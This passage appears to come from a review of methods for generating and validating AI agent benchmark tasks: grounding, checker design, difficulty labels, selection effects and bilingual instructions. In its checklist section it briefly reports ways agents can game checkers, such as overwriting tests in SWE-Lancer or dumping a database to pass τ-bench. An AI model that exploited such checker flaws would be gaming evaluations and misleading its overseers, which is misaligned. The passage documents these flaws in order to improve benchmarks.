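The steps are valid, but the task as a whole makes no sense for this user. A checker that looks for the event and the reminder could still work as intended, but it would fail an agent that noticed the date and asked whether the user meant the 2025 ceremony, which is what a good assistant should do.

Human reviewers could easily approve this task, because each step follows logically from the earlier ones. Reviewers used that criterion for coherence when Xie and colleagues had people rate 100 tasks, and 91% passed. It would be better to ask whether this persona, on the date shown on this computer, would want the final result. One example can't show how common the problem is, but the coherence rating doesn't rule out that it is common.

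### Grounding

The main way to prevent contradictions is grounding, which means restricting the generator to facts about the actual environment. The generator can collect these facts itself, or a program can supply them.

*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the generator explore the environment before it proposes tasks. The tasks are for training agents, not testing them, and involve GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and the database system PostgreSQL. The generator, Qwen3-32B, reads the descriptions of the available tools and lists broad categories of work. For each category, it uses the tools to find out what the environment contains, then proposes tasks. A further check confirms that everything the tasks mention exists.

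According to Lyu and colleagues, tasks that earlier methods generated from the tools' documentation often referred to things that didn't exist. Documentation can describe how to edit a Notion page, but not which pages a particular user has. Lyu and colleagues' experiments measure how well agents learn from the data produced by the exploration, not how many contradictions the exploration prevents.

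Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, give the task generator the facts instead. A model first writes a small simulated environment as a Python program and fills it with data. The generator receives all of this data, with the rule "Use only entities that actually exist in the provided init_config" (the starting data). It writes the request, a sequence of tool calls that completes it, the expected result, and a reason why only one answer is correct. A program runs the calls to confirm that they succeed and produce the expected changes. The benchmark has 234 basic tasks of this kind in 59 environments.

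Supplying the data works well as long as it all fits in the prompt. Letting the generator explore can work for larger environments, but it may miss something. If it finds the clinic's staff meeting on Thursday but misses a second one that afternoon, it might write "move this Thursday's staff meeting", which would be ambiguous.

Running the tool calls proves that one solution works, but not that it is the only one. If all four dentists were also free at 13:00 on Tuesday, the calls that move the meeting to 14:00 would still succeed. The generator's explanation of why only one answer is correct is useful to a reviewer, but it is only a claim by the model that wrote the task.

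A task can also be grounded and still not make sense. The steps in the graduation example came from an agent's work in a real desktop environment, so the application and the event both existed.

Rewriting a task later can also undo its grounding. Yang and colleagues turn each task into seven dialogues, one with a clear and cooperative user and six with difficult users. One difficult user leaves out important details, and another adds contradictory conditions. The expected result is the same in all seven dialogues. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged success rates of 42.9% on the clear versions, 33.7% on the contradictory ones and 23.5% on those with missing details.

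Some of these drops, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the agents, may come from the tasks instead. The rewriting model has to keep the original task recoverable, if necessary by asking the user, and another model checks the dialogues. But if either model misjudges a case, the request no longer determines the answer that the checker expects. An agent that then points out a contradiction and stops has responded reasonably, but it fails the task.

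### Writing the instruction first or last

A pipeline can write the instruction first and then look for a solution, or start from a sequence of actions and write an instruction to match. The two orders tend to cause different errors.

An instruction written first usually has a clear purpose, because the generator starts from something a user might want. But nothing guarantees that the environment contains what the user mentions, that the tools can do the work, or that the checker has the right answer. The upper rows of the table of contradictions list the errors that can result.

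Writing a task from a completed run avoids most mismatches between its parts, because an agent has already carried out the actions. The instruction may still misdescribe the run or treat something accidental in it as a goal, as probably happened when the scrolling stopped at June 2024.

Lyu and colleagues use both orders. They write an instruction and have the agent attempt it. Because most attempts fail, they then infer a new instruction from the run. Before inferring it, they delete the agent's reasoning, which may describe a success when the tool returned an error. The new instruction must describe the outcome instead of listing the actions, and it can't include anything that the run doesn't support. These rules would have kept both the scrolling and the time of the ceremony out of AgentSynth's instructions.

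In one experiment, agents trained on the same Notion runs with either the original or the inferred instructions. The agent trained on the original instructions completed 7.1% of the test tasks, and the one trained on the inferred instructions completed 14.2%. These percentages fit a test of 28 tasks, so the agents probably completed two and four tasks respectively. This is weak evidence that the inferred instructions work better, even though a score that gives partial credit also rose, from 65.6 to 70.1.

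A pipeline can also choose the actions before anyone carries them out, as TASTE does with sequences of tools. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) draws operations at random from the interfaces of Slack, Google Calendar, Box (a file service) and Linear (a project-management tool). Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro then writes a request that requires all of these operations, along with a checker and, in some cases, the starting data. Reviewers confirm that the agent can find every identifier it needs and that the necessary operations and permissions exist. The benchmark has 224 tasks.

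As with TASTE, the resulting requests can sound odd. In one calendar task for an astronomy club, the user asks the agent to create an event for a meteor-watching party and then, a few sentences later, to update it with the location. A person would normally give the location at the start. The random draw probably included both creating and updating an event, so the model had to write a request that used both.

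The same request puts the party on "this Saturday at midnight", which could mean the beginning or the end of Saturday. If the checker accepts only one of these, it rejects a reasonable reading. Running a reference solution wouldn't reveal this, because the solution already contains one of the two dates.

### Demands that only the checker contains

How a checker decides success also affects which contradictions matter. Pysklo and colleagues compare the data before and after the run, so an agent that enters the party's location immediately reaches the same final state as one that adds it later. A checker that required two separate operations would reject the first agent, even though it is more efficient.

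Yang and colleagues' checker is closer to that second kind. It checks the final state and also requires every essential call from the reference sequence, in a permitted order. For example, an agent has to check that a room is available before booking it. Such a requirement can be a real rule, and the agent's prompt describes the environment's constraints. But an agent that got the same information from a different tool would fail even if it had followed every instruction.

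No model succeeded on more than 44.9% of the tasks, even with clear, cooperative users. Calls in the wrong order were the most common reason for failure among the four models whose errors Yang and colleagues analyzed. Counting the failed runs that ended in the correct state would show how many of the failures come from the required order.

A checker that compares states can also impose requirements that the task doesn't state. In Agent-Diff, an agent fails if it makes any change that doesn't match an expected one, unless the change affects a field on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. This rule catches an agent that deletes a patient's appointment while doing the task. But each expected change is also classed as added, deleted or updated. If an agent moved the clinic's meeting by deleting the old entry and creating a new one, a checker that expected an update would reject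 it, even though the meeting was now at the right time.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based the 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist on their distinction between task validity and outcome validity. Ten items concern task validity, covering the tools, the environment and the implementation. Twenty concern outcome validity, and which of these apply depends on the type of checker. The other 13 concern reporting, such as whether the developers publish the tasks, acknowledge known flaws and give the score an agent would get by doing nothing.

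They based the items on their own experience, known flaws and the practices of 17 popular benchmarks, then applied the items to ten of the 17. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. The table shows some of the larger flaws and one in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they used as a separate case study.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
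| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests that check its work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some checkers only search for a piece of text, so an agent can pass by printing the whole database | With the do-nothing flaw, scores can be 40 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | For one type of attack, the checker looks for a command in a log without confirming that it ran | Scores were 32.5 points too high |
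| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores were about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the developers wrote the tasks, which broke 13 of 46 | One agent's score was 28 points too low |
| WebArena | The checker ignores wrong additions to an answer and accepts some empty replies | Scores were 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

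The OSWorld figure is the maximum possible, since the broken tasks make up 28% of that section. These tasks also show that instructions based on a live website can stop matching it when the site changes. This could happen even if a generator explored the site before writing them, so one checklist item calls for an environment that stays fixed after release. The project's repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, includes patches for the OSWorld tasks and for the do-nothing flaw in τ-bench.

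People wrote, collected or checked the tasks in these benchmarks, so contradictions aren't limited to generated tasks. The results don't show whether generators cause more or fewer contradictions, because the study counts benchmarks with at least one problem, not individual faulty tasks, and has no comparable group of generated benchmarks.

Several of the items apply directly to a generated task:

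| Item | Requirement | What to check in the clinic task |
|---|---|---|
| T.7 | The reference answer is correct | All four dentists are free on Tuesday at 14:00, and at no earlier hour |
| T.8 | An agent can complete the task | The staff meeting exists, and every dentist has an email address |
| O.a.1 | The checker accepts equivalent wording | "2 pm" counts as 14:00 |
| O.b.1 | The checker handles negation | "Not at 14:00" doesn't count as 14:00 |
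| O.g.1 | The checker accepts every successful final state | An agent may delete the meeting and create it again |
| O.g.2 | The checker also looks at what should stay the same | Patient appointments haven't changed |
| O.g.3 | A trivial change isn't enough to pass | The answer isn't simply the first hour of the week |

Two more items are useful for a whole set of tasks. One is to have a program that can solve every task automatically, and the other is to examine surprising results in trial runs closely. If capable agents always fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard tasks, those tasks may have shortcuts.

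The checklist has no items on personas, categories, difficulty tiers or pairs of instructions in two languages, so developers whose templates include these have to add their own items. It also doesn't cover whether the user would want the result, so the graduation tasks could pass its items on correct answers and solvable tasks.

A good score on the checklist doesn't guarantee sound tasks, either. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks on all ten task-validity items, partly because its developers had verified the answers by hand. They recorded the do-nothing flaw under outcome validity, although they also use it as their example of failed task validity. Keren and colleagues later tested their own check on eight faulty airline tasks from the same family of benchmarks. A benchmark can therefore earn a point because its developers followed a procedure, even if the procedure missed some errors.

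Checking each generated task against the items is safer than checking the benchmark once as a whole. But at one minute per item, a person would need about 121 hours to apply the seven items in the table to the 1,040 tasks that ClawEnvKit produced in 18 hours.

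## What a difficulty tier measures

A task can pass every consistency check and still have a misleading difficulty label. If a benchmark lists the clinic task as "medium", the word can mean three different things.

| Meaning | Where the value comes from | Value for the clinic task |
|---|---|---|
| Requested difficulty | A word in the generator's prompt | "Medium" |
| Structural difficulty | A count of steps, applications, constraints or distractors | Two applications, four dentists, 46 calendar entries |
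| Measured difficulty | How often a panel of agents fails the task | 0.3, if three of ten agents fail |

For a panel of M agents, the measured difficulty of a task is

measured difficulty = (1 / M) × Σ (1 − s),

where s is one agent's success rate on the task and the sum runs over all the agents.

The three values can differ. If the clinic hired a fifth dentist who was always free, the agent would have one more calendar to check, but the answer would stay the same. If Lin Yue wrote "the usual people" instead of "all four dentists", agents might fail more often even though none of the counts had changed. Readers who see that an agent scored 60% on "hard" tasks will probably assume that other agents struggle with those tasks too. Only the measured value can confirm this, and it applies only to a particular panel of agents and falls as agents improve.

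### Asking for easy, medium or hard

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* tests how well the difficulty level requested in a prompt predicts measured difficulty, though for question answering rather than agent tasks. GPT-4o mini wrote math problems, language-understanding questions on academic subjects, and commonsense questions at four requested levels, from elementary school to professional. The researchers then had 21 models answer the questions and used the average error rate as the measured difficulty.

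They compared the two with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.115 for math, 0.062 for commonsense and 0.037 for language understanding. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other explains, so even in math the requested level explained only about 1%. When GPT-4o mini instead rated the language-understanding questions after writing them, the correlation was only 0.089.

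The generator is only partly responsible for these low figures. Even the official difficulty levels of the human-written problems, which come from the MATH collection, had a correlation of only 0.178 with the models' error rates. Problems that are hard for students aren't necessarily hard for language models. The panel also included several small, old models, such as Vicuna 7B, whose mistakes may be only weakly related to those of a current model.

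GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, but there is similar evidence from a newer generator and from tasks with tools. *Simulate to Generalize* used GLM-4.7 to write training tasks labeled easy, medium or hard, and a judge to reject tasks that didn't match their labels. GLM-5.1 then attempted the accepted tasks, and about 52% of them led to a successful run. The last column gives approximate success rates for each label, based on that figure and the label's shares of the tasks and of the successful runs.

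| Tasks | Share of tasks | Share of successful runs | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 34% | 32% | 49% |
| Hard | 37% | 38% | 54% |
| One application | 57% | 74% | 68% |
| Two applications | 29% | 20% | 36% |
| Three applications | 14% | 6% | 23% |

GLM-5.1 did almost as well on "hard" tasks as on "easy" ones, even though a judge had checked the labels. The number of applications a task involved predicted its success much better. Some runs failed because of the simulated environment rather than the agent, which may exaggerate the effect of extra applications. But the labels would still be nearly useless for choosing tasks that GLM-5.1 is likely to fail.

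### The generator's own error rate

The researchers behind *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* got a better label by having the generator answer its own questions. It answers question i a total of T times, and the label is the share of answers that differ from the answer key:

γᵢ = (1 / T) × Σ 1[āᵢⱼ ≠ aᵢ].

Here aᵢ is the answer in the key, āᵢⱼ is the model's answer on attempt j, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. If the model answers a question ten times and four of its answers differ from the key, γ is 0.4.

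This raised the correlation between the label and measured difficulty to 0.415 for language understanding. In the finished system, BenchMaker, the correlation was between 0.445 and 0.461 for the three subjects. For math, it was 0.444 with GPT-4o as the generator and 0.386 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A correlation of 0.45 explains about 20% of the variation in rank, so the label is good enough to separate a broadly easier group of questions from a harder one, but not to grade individual questions.

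The label is also noisy when T is small. With ten attempts at a question that the model gets wrong half the time, the measured success rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. More attempts take little compute for short questions, but they would take much more for an agent task that requires 50 actions.

BenchMaker uses γ to make its questions harder as it goes. It starts from a description of what the benchmark should test and works as follows:

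1. The generator lists attributes that a question can have, and strategies for making questions difficult, such as requiring more reasoning steps.
2. It receives random attributes, a strategy and some of the hardest earlier questions, and writes several new questions, checking each part as it goes. The program keeps the question whose vocabulary differs most from the examples.
3. The generator answers the question repeatedly, which gives γ.
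4. If its most common answer disagrees with the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and chooses one.
5. Questions with a high γ become examples for later rounds, so the difficulty gradually rises.

The table shows how the math questions changed as the researchers added these parts. A model judge scored the answer keys, with human-written problems set to 1. Word variety is the entropy of word frequencies, which is higher for a richer vocabulary. Result variety is the average Hamming distance between questions, based on which models answer them correctly.

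| Math questions | Answer keys | Word variety | Result variety | Error rate on hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.692 | 7.11 | 0.366 | 57.0% |
| With steps to increase variety | 0.660 | 8.63 | 0.365 | 54.8% |
| With checks while writing | 0.928 | 8.64 | 0.377 | 48.1% |
| With disputed keys resolved | 0.987 | 8.67 | 0.372 | 43.4% |
| With hard examples | 0.971 | 8.69 | 0.390 | 60.1% |
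| With difficulty strategies (full system) | 0.922 | 8.93 | 0.407 | 65.0% |
| Written by people (MATH) | 1.000 | 8.03 | 0.363 | 65.2% |

The steps meant to increase variety enriched the vocabulary but did not change the variety in results. That variety increased only later, when the questions became harder, and added difficulty alone can raise the average Hamming distance. The researchers also found that personas added little variety to the math problems, especially in meaning.

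The full system matches the human-written problems in difficulty, with a 65% error rate on the hardest questions. However, its answer keys are less accurate than before the last two steps, so some of the added difficulty may come from wrong keys.

### Valid questions that turn out to be easy

A generator can follow its instructions well and still write questions that are too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, neither of which involves tools. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage, and CondaQA's are about the implications of a negated statement.

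After several rounds of improving the prompts, 88.7% of the generated DROP questions and 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions were valid under the original guidelines. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated questions with human-written ones, without knowing which were which, and preferred the generated ones slightly more often. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated questions were simpler and followed the definitions more literally.

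Five models then answered both kinds of question. DROP scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and CondaQA scores measure the proportion of correct answers.

| Model | DROP, by people | DROP, generated | CondaQA, by people | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
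| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

Every model did better on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. The main exception was a stricter CondaQA score, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for four versions of a passage. Llama did so for 51.2% of the human-written sets and 36.4% of the generated ones.

Some of the gap could come from faults in the older, human-written tests. Gill and colleagues asked three people to answer each generated question and dropped the question if no two agreed. Any ambiguous questions left in the human-written tests would lower scores and make those tests look harder. In the earlier comparison, the researchers accepted only 58.1% of the human-written CondaQA questions as valid.

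Gill and colleagues suggest that their prompts may also have made the questions easier. To get valid questions, they broke the writing into small steps with a filter for each requirement, which may have removed the complications that make a question hard. The same could happen in an agent pipeline that rejects every task its judge marks as confusing.

### Building difficulty from steps

Structural difficulty is easier to control than requested difficulty, because a program can count steps. Xie and colleagues used this approach in AgentSynth, the pipeline that produced the graduation reminder. It relies on the fact that an agent can carry out small steps one at a time more easily than it can plan and complete all of them from a single instruction. It makes tasks in a simulated Ubuntu desktop, mostly with GPT-4.1:

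1. A model receives a persona from Persona Hub and a screenshot of the desktop, and proposes a simple subtask. For a senator who wants evidence about prison reform, it proposed searching for recent statistics on reoffending. Subtasks that involve logging in, sending email or posting on social media are not allowed.
2. An agent carries out the subtask in at most ten actions. GPT-4.1 describes each action in words, and a second model turns the description into a click at a certain point on the screen or into keystrokes.
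3. A verifier lists the subtask's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded and how much it completed.
4. If the agent completed only part of the subtask, another model rewrites the description to match.
5. A model looks at the earlier subtasks and the latest screenshot and proposes a follow-up, such as searching for older statistics. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until there are enough subtasks.
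6. A final model summarizes the subtasks as one instruction. The senator's final task is to collect reoffending rates for four decades, enter them in a spreadsheet and draw a chart.

A task's level, from 1 to 6, is the number of subtasks it includes. Level 6 tasks typically take 40 to 60 actions. The pipeline produced more than 6,000 tasks, and each full sequence cost about $0.60.

Xie and colleagues tested four models on 50 tasks per level.

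| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 18% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

These scores date from June 2025 and are now only of historical interest. They were low even then because the models worked from screenshots without help finding where to click, and often missed. People completed 70% of a sample of 20 tasks at level 6.

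The decline from level 1 to level 6 shows that longer tasks were harder for these agents. But 4% of 50 tasks is only two tasks, so the test can't distinguish the upper levels from one another. The decline also doesn't fit a simple model in which agents succeed or fail at each subtask independently. If o4-mini had an 18% chance of completing each subtask, it would complete two in a row only about 3% of the time (0.18²), but it scored 14% at level 2. Its successes were probably concentrated in tasks with software it could operate, where an agent that completed one subtask often completed the next.

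More subtasks don't always mean more work, either. In the graduation example, the level 5 instruction leaves out the scrolling that level 4 requires. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their levels mainly reflect length, and that a short task can be difficult if it involves an unfamiliar program or a judgment that depends on context. Keren and colleagues made tasks much harder without adding any tool calls, by withholding information and giving the user more demands.

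Xie and colleagues had people review 100 tasks, about 16 from each level.

| Question for the reviewers | Yes |
|---|---|
| Could a real person plausibly do this with ordinary software? | 87% |
| Does each subtask follow from the earlier ones? | 91% |
| Does the task suit the persona? | 94% |
| Did the verifier judge the agent's run correctly? | 89% |

The answers to these questions affect how to interpret the scores, though none of the questions is about whether a level 5 task is harder than a level 3 task. If 13% of the tasks aren't feasible or realistic, flawed tasks may have caused some of the failures at every level, including on some of the six level 6 tasks that people failed. The verifier's mistakes matter most where success is rare. If it wrongly passed one failed run in 25, that alone would produce the 4% success rate at level 6.

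### Tiers and domain counts in one benchmark

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) provides both kinds of label for the same agent tasks. It has 206 tasks in a simulated office with email, a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. Its task writers assigned each task to a basic, intermediate or complex tier and listed the domains it involves, such as messages and calendar.

| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
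|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Intermediate | 121 | 42.1% | 37.2% |
| Complex | 68 | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| One domain | 122 | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| Two domains | 53 | 34.0% | 26.4% |
| Three domains | 24 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Four domains | 7 | 14.3% | 0% |

Both models did worst on the basic tasks and best on the intermediate ones. Sonnet 4.5 passed two of the 17 basic tasks. Even with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate, about 3% to 34%, is below its 42.1% on intermediate tasks. Success fell steadily as tasks involved more domains, although the groups also differ in other ways and only seven tasks involve four domains.

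Singh and colleagues don't know why the basic tasks were so hard. Fifty-four tasks required operations that the agents had no access to or concerned a different user from the one whose data was loaded. Only one of these tasks was basic, so these problems can't explain the result.

Sonnet 4.5 passed more of those 54 tasks (48.1%) than of the other 152 (28.3%). One likely reason is lenient checking, since a model judge alone graded 42.6% of the 54, compared with 13.2% of the rest. Some strict checkers could instead lower the pass rate, because they search the answer for a pattern's literal text rather than applying the pattern, and so can reject a correct answer. Someone would have to read the 17 basic tasks and the agents' runs to tell whether their results reflect difficulty, faulty tasks or chance.

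### Tuning a template to a target

If neither words nor counts reliably predict failure, a developer can adjust the template until agents fail as often as intended. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called BeTaL. The developer chooses a target model, o4-mini in the paper, and the success rate it should have, such as 50%. A second model, the designer, picks values for the template's parameters. A program generates a small set of tasks with these values, the target model attempts them, and the designer uses the result to pick new values. After ten rounds, the program keeps the values that came closest to the chosen success rate.

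The three test cases were arithmetic puzzles, questions about objects that move on a grid, and an agent task based on τ-bench's airline domain. The agent task's parameters included the number of actions (one to six), the number of passengers and bags, whether the trip was direct, and whether the user wanted the cheapest flight or the earliest arrival. The table shows how far o4-mini's success rate was from the target, in percentage points, averaged over targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

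| How the parameters were chosen | Arithmetic | Grid | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.2 | 25.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5, without feedback | 28.3 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4, without feedback | 20.8 | 39.1 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, without feedback | 11.7 | 26.1 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5, with feedback | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Grok 4, with feedback | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with feedback | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

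Without feedback, the designers often did no better than chance on the puzzles, so the weak link between requested and measured difficulty isn't limited to GPT-4o mini. They beat chance on the airline tasks, probably because they could reason about counts such as the number of actions. Feedback helped GPT-5 and Grok 4 a lot, and Opus 4.1 mainly on the grid. The margins of error are wide because Dsouza and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times.

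The tuning also looked better during the search than afterward. GPT-5's airline parameters missed the target by 5.3 points during the search but by 13.2 on a larger set of new tasks. When a program picks the best of ten results from small samples, it tends to pick one that came close to the target partly by luck.

On the airline tasks, the largest misses came at the 90% target, so the designers had trouble making the tasks easy enough. Dsouza and colleagues attribute this to the subject, which they consider inherently hard. Faulty tasks could produce the same pattern, because no choice of parameters could bring the success rate to 90% if more than 10% of the tasks were impossible. Dsouza and colleagues assume that their program generates correct solutions, which is reasonable for arithmetic but less certain for airline requests in natural language.

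A target for the average success rate also does not determine how difficult the individual tasks are. An agent can average 50% because it has an even chance on every task, or because half the tasks are trivial and the other half are impossible.

Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, use feedback on single tasks instead. They want an agent to practice in a new environment and write down lessons for later. GPT-5.4 explores the environment, invents a task and completes it to show that it is possible. GPT-5.4-mini then attempts the task repeatedly. The task is too easy if GPT-5.4-mini succeeds three times without failing, and too hard if it fails eight times. In either case GPT-5.4 revises the task, up to five times. The useful tasks are those that GPT-5.4-mini fails at first but completes three times in a row once it has a written hint.

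In 90 sessions with AppWorld, GPT-5.4 made 183 task revisions, or about two per session. The number fell to 118 after Edy and colleagues added notes from earlier sessions and a survey of the environment. So although GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4o mini, its estimates of how difficult a task would be for another model from its own family were still often wrong. It could correct the task once it had the results.

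The test for easy tasks is also fairly rough. An agent with success rate p passes three times in a row with probability p³. If the agent completes a task 90% of the time, that probability is 73%, so the task still has a 27% chance of not being classed as too easy.

Labels from both methods go out of date. A benchmark that Dsouza and colleagues tuned to be hard for o4-mini may be only moderately hard for a stronger model, and the tasks from Daedalus suit GPT-5.4-mini. A developer who publishes such a label should therefore name the model and the date.

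### Faults that look like difficulty

A more serious weakness of measured difficulty is that agents also fail faulty tasks. When BenchMaker's researchers corrected the answer keys for its math questions, the error rate on the hardest ones fell from 54.8% to 43.4%, although they hadn't tried to make the questions easier. At least some of the original difficulty had come from keys that marked correct answers as wrong. A wrong key also raises γ, so a system that collects questions with a high γ will tend to collect wrong keys as well.

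*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in agent tasks. Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Contributors propose tasks, each with a reference solution and a checker, and reviewers accept or reject them. The records for version 3 cover 639 tasks and 28,801 runs, which cost $105,933. In 125 tasks, no agent passed legitimately.

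The researchers sorted these 125 tasks by applying a series of checks and stopping at the first that fit.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| At least half of the failures came from the infrastructure | 8 |
| An agent could pass only by getting around the checker | 4 |
| The reference solution passed every time it ran | 78 |
| Too little evidence that the task can be solved | 21 |

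Of the 125 tasks, 78 were certified as unsolved but apparently solvable. The other 47 are not reliable evidence of what agents can't do, because 26 are faulty and 21 are uncertain. At least 21% of the tasks are therefore faulty, and the figure rises to 38% if all the uncertain ones are too.

Agents scored 0% on two of the tasks for very different reasons. In one, agents failed all 33 runs, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (word fragments), although the reference solution works. In the other, infrastructure failures ended all 18 runs before the agent had done any real work.

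Even certification is fairly weak evidence. For 53 of the 78 tasks, the reference solution ran only once. An instruction can also be ambiguous, such as "this Saturday at midnight", even when the reference solution passes. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues therefore don't claim that the certified tasks are hard for the intended reason.

The rejected proposals show why success rates alone can't identify the faults. A model read the review discussions for 555 proposals and assigned each a main reason for rejection.

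| Main reason for rejection | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Poor quality or wrong metadata | 45% |
| Agents can trick the checker | 41% |
| Broken or unpredictable | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
| Checker too narrow, or task too hard | 10% |

An ambiguous task and a truly difficult one can both have a success rate of 17%. Tasks with a checker that agents can trick look moderately difficult, so a developer who investigates only the tasks with the lowest success rates would miss many of them.

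For tasks that at least one agent passed, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also measured the number of output tokens in the shortest successful run. The median was 24,829 tokens for 217 tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for 129 tasks that they passed more often. If one picks a task at random from each group, the rarely passed one has the higher count 75% of the time. Some of this difference is automatic, because the shortest of ten successful runs will usually be shorter than a task's only successful run. The average length of successful runs would avoid this problem and could help distinguish long tasks from tasks that are merely unclear.

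### Keeping only the tasks that agents fail

Developers who want a hard benchmark often generate many tasks and keep those that a strong agent fails. This also increases the share of faulty tasks. Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 5% are faulty, and that agents always fail the faulty ones. If the agent also fails 30% of the sound tasks, the failures are

- 50 faulty tasks, and
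- 0.30 × 950 = 285 sound tasks.

Of the 335 tasks that the developer keeps, 50 are faulty, which is about 15%. Selecting for failure has tripled the share of faulty tasks without adding a single new fault. In general, if a share e of the tasks is faulty and the agent fails a share f of the sound ones,

faulty share after selection = e / (e + (1 − e) × f).

The problem gets worse as agents improve, because they fail fewer sound tasks but just as many impossible ones.

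| Failure rate on sound tasks | Faulty share among the failed tasks |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 2% | 72% |

Using several agents has a similar effect. If a developer keeps only tasks that three agents all fail, and each independently fails 30% of the sound ones, then f is 0.3³ = 2.7% and about 66% of the remaining tasks are faulty. Real agents tend to fail the same tasks, so f would be between 2.7% and 30%, and the faulty share between 15% and 66%.

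This selection effect may be one reason OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently. It can also occur in pipelines that don't explicitly aim for failures. For example, DeepResearchEval's search-necessity filter would probably keep a question with no clear answer.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide where to look for faults. In the example, reviewers would see all 50 impossible tasks by reading only the 335 that agents failed. But most tasks whose checker accepts incorrect work are among the 665 that agents passed, so reviewers would also need to read a sample of those.

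## When two instructions in two languages set the same task

A template with two language fields gives each task two instructions, and either can be wrong. The two instructions may also set different tasks. In the clinic example, the English and Chinese requests share one calendar and one checker, so both should give an agent the same job.

### Four kinds of equivalence

| Equivalence | What it requires | How the clinic pair could fail |
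|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Both instructions ask for the same result under the same conditions | The Chinese has 最晚 ("latest") where the English has "earliest" |
| Same accepted answers | The checker accepts correct work in either language | The checker searches the emails for "Tuesday" and rejects 周二 |
| Same difficulty | An agent equally skilled in both languages would succeed equally often | The calendar is in English, so only an agent with the Chinese instruction has to match 员工会议 to "Staff meeting" |
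| Same naturalness | Real users would be about equally likely to phrase the request this way | The Chinese uses 移动, which suggests moving an object, for "move" a meeting |

A pair of instructions can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an instruction can be in flawless Chinese but still ask for the latest hour, and a task can have the right answer even if the translation is awkward.

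Natural wording in both languages can also conflict with equal difficulty. Suppose that on a Monday an English-speaking user asks for a meeting "next Thursday". This could mean Thursday of the current week or of the following one, but the natural Chinese translation, 下周四, can only mean the following week. The translation would remove the ambiguity and make the task easier.

### Three ways to write a pair

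Developers usually finish writing the task in one language and then translate it. They can test the original before paying for any translation, but the translation tends to keep the original's phrasing and faults. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a question-answering pipeline that translates each test item in a single request. A model that translates each field separately may use different terms in the question and the answers.

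*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) used a model to translate the instructions for 50 airline tasks into Chinese. A program confirmed that every numeral, date, flight number and identifier appeared unchanged in the translation, but the only check on meaning was a single read-through. Such a program would miss 最晚 ("latest") in place of 最早 ("earliest"), since neither contains a numeral. It would also reject 下午两点, a natural translation of "2 pm", because the numeral 2 is missing.

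A generator can instead write both instructions in one call, as in the clinic example. This lets it choose a request that works well in both languages. But it has to write one instruction first, so the other will probably resemble a translation.

The remaining option is to write each instruction separately from one specification. For the clinic, the specification would state which meeting to move, the conditions and the correct hour. The phrasing of one instruction would not carry over into the other, but either could omit a condition or include an extra one.

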